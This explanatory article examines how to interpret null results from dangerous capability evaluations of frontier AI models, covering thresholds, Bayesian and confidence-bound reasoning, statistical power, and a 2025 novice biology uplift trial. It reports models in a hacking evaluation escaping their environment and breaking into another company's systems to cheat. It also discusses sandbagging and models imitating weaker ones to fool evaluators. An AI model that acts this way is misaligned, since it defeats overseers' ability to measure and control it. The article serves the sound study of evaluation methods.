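# Interpreting null results from dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI models

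## What is a null result, and what rests on it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), government institutes and independent testers run these tests before a model's release and sometimes after it. Most of the tests concern three dangers: a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it might carry out a serious cyberattack, or it might automate AI research, which could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. A null result is one that shows no dangerous capability, or no statistically significant effect of the model. Developers rely on null results when they decide that a model does not need stronger safeguards.

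### What the tests look like

In biology, testers often measure a model's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. They ask non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, give some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet, and have specialists judge whether the protocols would work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in one such study participants with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

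In a hacking test, the model usually works without human help. The model gets a terminal, an isolated network and a target, and testers check whether it finds a flaw in the target's software and writes code that exploits it. To test for automated AI research, they might give the model a typical engineering task, such as making a training program run faster, and compare its result with an experienced engineer's.

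Evaluators have four main kinds of test. Question sets probe knowledge and cost little. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, contains questions about things a malicious person might want to know. In agent tasks, such as the hacking test, the model acts through tools over many steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how its help compares with that of human colleagues. Human uplift trials compare groups of people working with and without the model. The more expensive tests give stronger evidence. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and come closer to real-world risk.

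How well a model does on any of these tests depends on elicitation, the work of getting it to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model given only to selected partners in April 2026, describes an example. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.) For the automated biology tests, Anthropic included a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse. It also supplied tools, rewrote prompts after studying the failures, and reported the highest score that any version reached. The slower tests with people had to use an earlier snapshot of the model, and Anthropic used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was comparable to the released model.

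### Thresholds, and what a developer may do below them

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, called CB-1 in the system cards, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic counts a third threshold, for automated AI research, as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly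 due in large part to automation. A fourth concerns AI systems with the access and skill to commit sabotage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI must secure a High model before deploying it, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind works under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Although the details differ, the Frontier Model Forum describes the tests in each framework as serving much the same purpose, which is to establish whether a model has one of the listed capabilities and inform what the developer does next.

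If the answer is no, the developer may release the model without the safeguards that the threshold would have triggered. At Anthropic, other duties also depend on the answer. A model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable". If the company's public risk report on such a model omits information that an outside researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the private version and publish comments. For models below the threshold, external review is generally optional, though Anthropic has invited it. Anthropic has also promised that if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

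A developer may release a model judged to be below a capability threshold, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking skills, and said that its policy, which has no threshold for hacking, had not required this.

### Four ways of finding nothing

People use the words "nothing found" for at least four different outcomes, and they support different conclusions.

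A null result can be a score that falls below a threshold. Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic biological scenarios with the help of Mythos Preview. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model when it worked alone with tools. Experts consistently constructed largely feasible plans. Their success shows that the task was possible and that the graders would pass a good answer. Without that comparison, the failures might only mean that the task was impossible. Even with this result, Anthropic remained uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

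A trial can also show no significant difference between people with and without the model. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. A real effect can be too small for a trial of that size to detect. The result does not contradict the study in which the model multiplied the odds of a feasible protocol by 4.7, because that study measured writing rather than laboratory work.

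A model can also score low because it refuses to answer questions, such as ones about a pathogen, that it could answer. Refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, which a determined user may get around and a thief who copies the model can remove. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers confirm whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Helpful-only versions exist largely to deal with refusal.

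Last, it's possible that nobody ran the test. Anthropic's definition of its automated-research threshold includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently focuses its evaluations on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to suit current models' strengths. That's a defensible use of limited effort, but without an evaluation of automated weapons research, the absence of a finding about it is not a null result.

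### Where the leading models stand

Tests of the leading models of late 2026 no longer give null results at the lower thresholds, so the null results that matter now are about the higher ones. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, a view it held "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusions three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The second CB-2 judgment relies partly on the first, because Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. If the September judgment was wrong, the later one probably is too. OpenAI rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity and has since announced that it cannot rule out Critical.

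These are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's figures from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model it released in November. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The same exercise thus produced a null result on feasibility and a large apparent effect on speed. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these system cards, agrees that the model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed the verdict. The objection seems right, because readers can't tell how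 close the model came to the threshold unless they know what would have counted as crossing it.

Anthropic may have come very close to its threshold for automated AI research. It reported in August that progress had sped up by less than the threshold factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

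By November, Anthropic had given two different answers, a day apart, on whether the threshold had been met. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it said that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But a reader who saw only the null result in the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic thought it stood relative to the threshold.

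### From a yes-or-no verdict to an overall judgment

Anthropic has also changed how much it requires of such verdicts. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, tied levels of capability to required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company then committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under that policy, a null result allowed Anthropic to continue. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise figure.

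Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also replaced fixed lists of controls for future capability levels with descriptions of what a strong argument for safety would have to establish. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses capabilities, threats and safeguards together. Anthropic announced in the Mythos Preview system card that it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", which the policy itself doesn't use. Each Risk Report must still address the yes-or-no question of whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

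One reason for the shift is that Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, which left the company with noisy trends and its staff's impressions. Another is that a null result matters less when safeguards are already in place. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological protections although it judged the model to be below CB-2, so an error in that judgment would do less harm than it would for an unprotected model. The drawback of the new approach is that much now depends on the quality of an argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk.

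The thresholds have also changed. In April Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of CB-2, as its policy then defined it, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the actors in question. It judged the model against a stricter reading, continuous access to something like a world-leading expert, and in May it revised the definition. The new wording may well track the danger better, but the April null result held only under the stricter reading.

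### Why failure proves less than success

When a model succeeds at a task, it shows that it has the ability. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This spoiled the evaluation as a measurement, but the break-in still showed that the models could hack. A failure can have several explanations. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or underperformed on purpose, or the test may have had poor prompts, missing tools, too small a budget or too few participants. A null result is good evidence of inability only to the extent that the testers have made these other explanations unlikely.

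Successful results also need careful interpretation, because they prove only what the model did. A helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the model's influence campaign had manipulated only simulated people.

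United Nations weapons inspectors faced the same asymmetry in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Finding a single hidden warhead would have proved that Iraq still had banned weapons, but finding an empty warehouse could mean that Iraq had disarmed, that it had hidden its weapons well, or that the inspectors had searched the wrong warehouse. Governments had to decide how much weight to give the inspectors' negative findings amid disputes over access and the burden of proof, and under heavy political pressure. The comparison with AI testing may fail at any of these points. Iraq was a state with a record of deceiving inspectors, whereas a model is software that its developer can copy, take apart and test thousands of times.

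## How much should "nothing found" change an estimate?

A null result should lower the probability that a model has a dangerous capability only to the extent that the result would be less likely if the model had the capability than if it didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the revised probability from three inputs: the probability of the capability before the test (the prior), the probability that the test detects the capability when it is present (the sensitivity), and the probability that the test is positive when the capability is absent (the false-positive rate).

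### A worked example

Suppose evaluators estimate a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and they use a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 lack it. Of the 800, 760 produce a null result. If the test's sensitivity is 95%, it misses only 10 of the 200 capable models, so 10 of the 770 null results come from capable models and the probability after a null result falls to about 1.3%. At a sensitivity of 60%, the test misses 80 capable models, and the probability falls only to 80 in 840, or about 9.5%. At a sensitivity of 5%, it misses 190, and the probability stays at 20% (190 in 950).

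The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a result as a single number: how much more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a null result, it is

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate),

which comes to 0.05, 0.42 and 1 in the three cases. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so people who disagree about how dangerous the model was likely to be can still agree on what the test added. At a sensitivity of 60%, someone who began at 50% should end near 30%, and someone who began at 2% should end just below 1%.

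The calculation also shows that a null result can be evidence that a capability is absent without proving it. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, applies the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to evaluations in its textbook section *Limitations*, which says they can confirm a capability but "cannot conclusively prove the absence" of one. That is right, since even the 95% test leaves a probability of 1.3%. But if a positive result would raise the probability, a null result has to lower it. With the 60% test, a positive result would occur 16% of the time and raise the probability from 20% to 75%. A null result would lower it to 9.5%, and the average of 75% and 9.5%, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 20%. Anyone who would be alarmed if a model succeeded therefore can't treat its failure as meaningless. The saying is literally true only for a test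 whose sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, and neither result from such a test is informative.

### Where the sensitivity figure comes from

Evaluators can't measure sensitivity on the model they are testing, because they don't know whether it has the capability. They need to run their procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, and count how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate, and without that rate nobody can weigh the null result.

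The effect of a null result also depends on the false-positive rate. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single null result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If the campaign also found harm in 85% of acceptable models, the same result would cut the odds by only a third. Developers who report only how often their attacks succeed omit the false-positive rate, which readers also need to interpret a null result.

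Developers can get high sensitivity by choosing an easy task that any dangerous model should manage. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a developer that calls its hacking challenges "effective rule-out evaluations" because models without these skills are unlikely to be much help to experts. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* accepts that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe. Suppose such a test has a sensitivity of 99% but a false-positive rate of 50%. A null result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 0.5%, while a positive result raises it only to about 33%. However, easy tests stop producing null results as models improve. Developers then need harder tests, which a dangerous model is less certain to pass.

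*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests whose sensitivity varies with the severity of the danger. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger at which any test succeeded. In this model, tests for dangers beyond the AI system's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The size of the error depends on how sensitive the tests are just below the true level. If that sensitivity is a constant rate r per unit of severity, the chance that the estimate falls at least d units short is e^(−rd). The chance of falling at least one full unit short is 37% at a rate of 1 and 5% at a rate of 3. Evaluators with many easy tests and few hard ones will therefore tend to underestimate the strongest systems most.

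### What a run of failures rules out

Evaluators who don't want to commit to a prior can instead ask which success rates the data leave open. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a success rate above the bound would fail every trial less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, which would require a prior.

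Kaur connects these counts to likelihood ratios by comparing how probable a clean record is at a given rate of harmful outputs and at half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, a clean record favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1, because both rates would usually produce no harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% bound, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. For a rate of one in 10,000, shifting the odds tenfold towards half that rate would take about 46,000 independent trials with no harmful outputs. Kaur argues that for even rarer harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

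Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1%, seeing no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than seeing a single one. This comparison is about whether a behaviour occurs at a given rate or half that rate. The principle that success proves more than failure still holds for whether the model can do something at all, since one genuine success shows that it can.

### Why a low rate may not reassure

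A user may be able to try many times. At a success rate of 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After n trials without a success, the upper bound (at 95% confidence) on a user's chance of at least one success in m tries is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). The data therefore don't rule out a 95% chance of success for a user who makes as many attempts as the testers did.

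| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound for one try | Upper bound for 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To hold the user's chance to 5%, testers need about 58 clean trials for every attempt the user might make.

How much repeated attempts help depends on the danger. An attacker who runs code against a target can often see at once whether it worked, and can easily try again. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks without learning which step went wrong. The attempts may also be far from independent. A 1% success rate could mean that the model has a small chance against every target, or that it always succeeds against one target in 100 and never against the others. In the second case, retrying doesn't help an attacker who wants to break into one particular bank, but an attacker who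 would accept any bank can gain a great deal by trying many of them.

Testers have not always given models repeated attempts. AI Lab Watch criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although people using a model for real work can often let it try several times.

### Testing the negative claim directly

A developer can formally test a claim that a capability is absent. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The evaluators choose a safety threshold p₀, the success rate they would consider too high. They start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above p₀, and reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that a model at or above p₀ would rarely do as badly.

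If the threshold is a 5% success rate and evaluators allow no successes, they need 59 trials, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail all 59 just under 5% of the time. However, a safe model with a true success rate of 1% would pass this test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to four successes in 181 trials also keeps the risk of clearing a dangerous model below 5%, and it clears the 1% model 96% of the time. The probability of clearing a safe model is the test's power, and a test with low power will often fail to support a true claim of safety.

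Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Evaluators update a likelihood ratio after each trial and stop once it is decisive. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is a success rate of 5% and the safe hypothesis is a rate of 1%. Each failure then multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by about 0.96, and each success multiplies them by 5. Evaluators who stop when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the safe hypothesis need 73 trials if the model never succeeds, and about 40 more for each success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that, when the capability is absent, their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed design with the same guarantees. This saving matters most for long agent tasks and expert-graded exercises, where each trial is expensive.

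Testing several capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If ten capabilities all sit exactly at their thresholds and evaluators test each at the 5% level, that chance is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, each capability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The Simes correction, which considers all the results together, is usually less strict. Corrections matter most when a developer acts on each clearance separately, for example by removing the safeguards against one danger. A developer who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests needs no correction to keep the risk of releasing a dangerous one below 5%, because a model with any dangerous capability must still pass the test for that capability.

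Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Such results can still be correct, and a model that fails 20 out of 20 trials may well be harmless. But a model with a 5% success rate would also fail all 20 trials 36% of the time, so 20 failures can't support a claim that the rate is below 5%.

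Small trials that compare groups of people can also miss a real effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend planning for 95% power and using an equivalence test. Researchers state in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, and claim a negative finding only if the data rule out an effect that large. This standard applies to laboratory trials such as the one with 153 participants, where the size of the effects that haven't been ruled out matters more than the lack of statistical significance.

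### What the formulas assume

All these bounds assume independent trials, but evaluators often build their questions from a few templates or run the same task repeatedly. If a model fails 50 attempts because its environment lacks a necessary tool, the 50 failures amount to one observation. Statisticians correct for milder clustering by dividing the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

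Adaptive testing has the same problem. Kaur points out that an expert who asks a model a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent repetition would have to start afresh, for example with a different expert. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 as an example of unclear counting. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported only that four prompts had produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced such a response, but not the share of all responses that were this harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

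Another assumption is that the tasks represent the threat. *New Report*, in which the US standards agency NIST announced its February 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

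Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. Harmful behaviour may occur mostly in situations the test rarely samples, so, as Kaur shows, finding no harmful results in a test puts no upper limit on harm in actual use unless something links the test to that use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that these queries came from ordinary users, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities should resemble attackers' requests. No large public collection of such requests exists.

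More trials can't always solve this problem. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that a finite set of tests can support statistical claims across several environments under certain conditions, but can't in general certify a rule that must hold in the worst case. Their impossibility result applies even to Boolean circuits of limited size, which are far simpler than a language model. Testing can therefore establish claims like "the model succeeds on fewer than 1% of tasks drawn from this set", but not that no prompt will make the model succeed.

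The last assumption is full effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a hacking benchmark. When a later team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. However many trials the first team had run, a confidence interval around its 5% would not have included the later figure, because the interval covers chance variation within one set-up, not the weakness of the set-up. AI Lab Watch discusses the same kind of failure at Meta and says that Meta's model did not turn out to have dangerous hacking ability, so the company had reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning.

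Weak elicitation therefore limits sensitivity no matter how many trials testers run. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a set-up would never bring out the capability. Sensitivity then can't exceed 70%, and in the example with a 20% prior, even an unlimited number of failed trials would leave a probability of about 7.3% that the model has the capability. Once testers have run enough trials, they gain more from improving the elicitation, or adding a test that would fail for different reasons, than from running more trials.

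### Lower bounds, and bounds relative to effort

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but there is no principled way to tell whether a failure reflects the best it can do. The model might succeed with further training, better tools, or information in the prompt that teaches it a missing skill. Testers may also have overlooked a route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart regard these limits as fundamental to any method that infers capability from observed behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, but its wording is "not yet", and it attributes the problem partly to an immature science.

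Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises this argument by describing an evaluator and a model in terms of the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that can draw all of its evaluator's distinctions and more can ignore the extra ones and answer as if it were less perceptive. But it can't fake a distinction it misses, because it has to give the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator knows are different. Passing a test therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability to tell inputs apart, but not a maximum. Mahran also proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour can't detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was cooperating.

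This proves that perfect concealment is possible, but not that it is likely. The theory leaves open whether a particular model could compute the imitation, which would require it to know how its evaluator perceives the inputs. In the Bayesian calculation, the possibility of deliberate underperformance is one more reason for sensitivity to fall short of 100%, but it doesn't bring the likelihood ratio to 1 unless a capable model would be as likely to fail as an incapable one. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent, which still allows it to be some evidence.

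Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations could set a useful upper bound on misuse by people. To assess misuse, testers need to know only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers and still find no way to cause harm, the attackers will probably fail too. Developers have advantages because they can use versions of the model without safeguards and can train it specifically for the dangerous task. These advantages last only while attackers can't obtain the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and in 2024 they judged that evaluations were not meeting this standard.

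OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, for harmful purposes, as an attacker might. It wanted to see whether the model could reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. A null result from such a test supports the claim that an attacker using about this much skill, data and computing power would not reach the threshold. This is an upper bound only for attackers who do no more than OpenAI did. Because the weights are downloadable, an attacker can spend longer and use methods invented after the tests.

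For misuse, null results can therefore set a bound relative to the effort spent on testing, provided that the testers state their effort, can show that it exceeds the attackers', and repeat the work as elicitation improves. The case for such a bound is much weaker when the danger is that an AI system causes harm on its own initiative. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a misaligned system might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out of it, so the skill of human attackers is no longer the right comparison.

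## What did the largest laboratory trial with a null result show?

The laboratory trial with 153 participants is a good test case for interpreting a null result because its organisers designed it carefully and published enough detail for others to work out what it could have missed. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. By then, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in an essay for METR that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work of making a virus.

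### How the trial worked

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hold the AI group back. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

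Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had five tasks, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff set the objectives but supplied no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

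The organisers registered the main outcome in advance, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so neither group could look better by losing its weakest members. They also blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices. Four people in that group reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

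The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain equipment or materials, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to join the steps into a single project. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. Both groups worked under the same conditions, so these differences matter less for the comparison between the groups than for any estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

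### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

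On the single tasks, the AI group was ahead in four out of five:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell growing came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group had a significant lead on that task, 80% to 63% (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at cell growing about six days sooner.

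Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had completed 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a later step in a task has already completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for this ordering, they still estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

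A further analysis pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% probability that the effect was positive. The upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Even so, the results together suggest a modest benefit more than no benefit.

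### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people. Under those assumptions, 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a significant result. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the sequence, so one or two lucky participants could change how the groups compare.

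Suppose that AI had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of this size would be

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048.

A doubling would be a true difference of 0.066, or about 1.37 standard errors, but a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors. By this normal approximation, the trial had about a 39% chance of detecting a doubling. The approximation is poor when so few people succeed, so Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which lowers the chance to about 29%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, but a doubling would have given it only about ten.

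The paper's power analysis leads to a similar conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, here a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17.4%. Power was low mainly because the success rate was low. If 18.8% of the internet group had succeeded, as planned, the same number of participants would have given a better than 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At the actual success rate, a 90% chance would require about 350 people per group.

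The split between the groups is more informative than the lack of a significant difference. Nine people completed the core sequence. About half of them should have come from the AI group if AI made no difference, and about two thirds if AI doubled the success rate. The likelihood ratios below compare the probability of the actual split, four and five, under various effects with its probability under no effect. The last column assumes that the stated effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand.

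| Effect of AI on the success rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.41 | 29% |
| Tripled | 0.15 | 13% |
| Multiplied by five | 0.03 | 3% |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold effect and fairly weak evidence against a doubling.

The trial was much more informative about the success rate. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on that group's rate at about 11.5%. Fewer than one in eight similar novices would probably have completed the sequence with mid-2025 models and eight weeks in a good laboratory.

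### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Most forecasters had predicted a higher success rate. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Even the superforecasters' figure for the AI group is above the upper confidence bound of 11.5%, so the trial clearly contradicted these forecasts despite its low power to compare the two groups.

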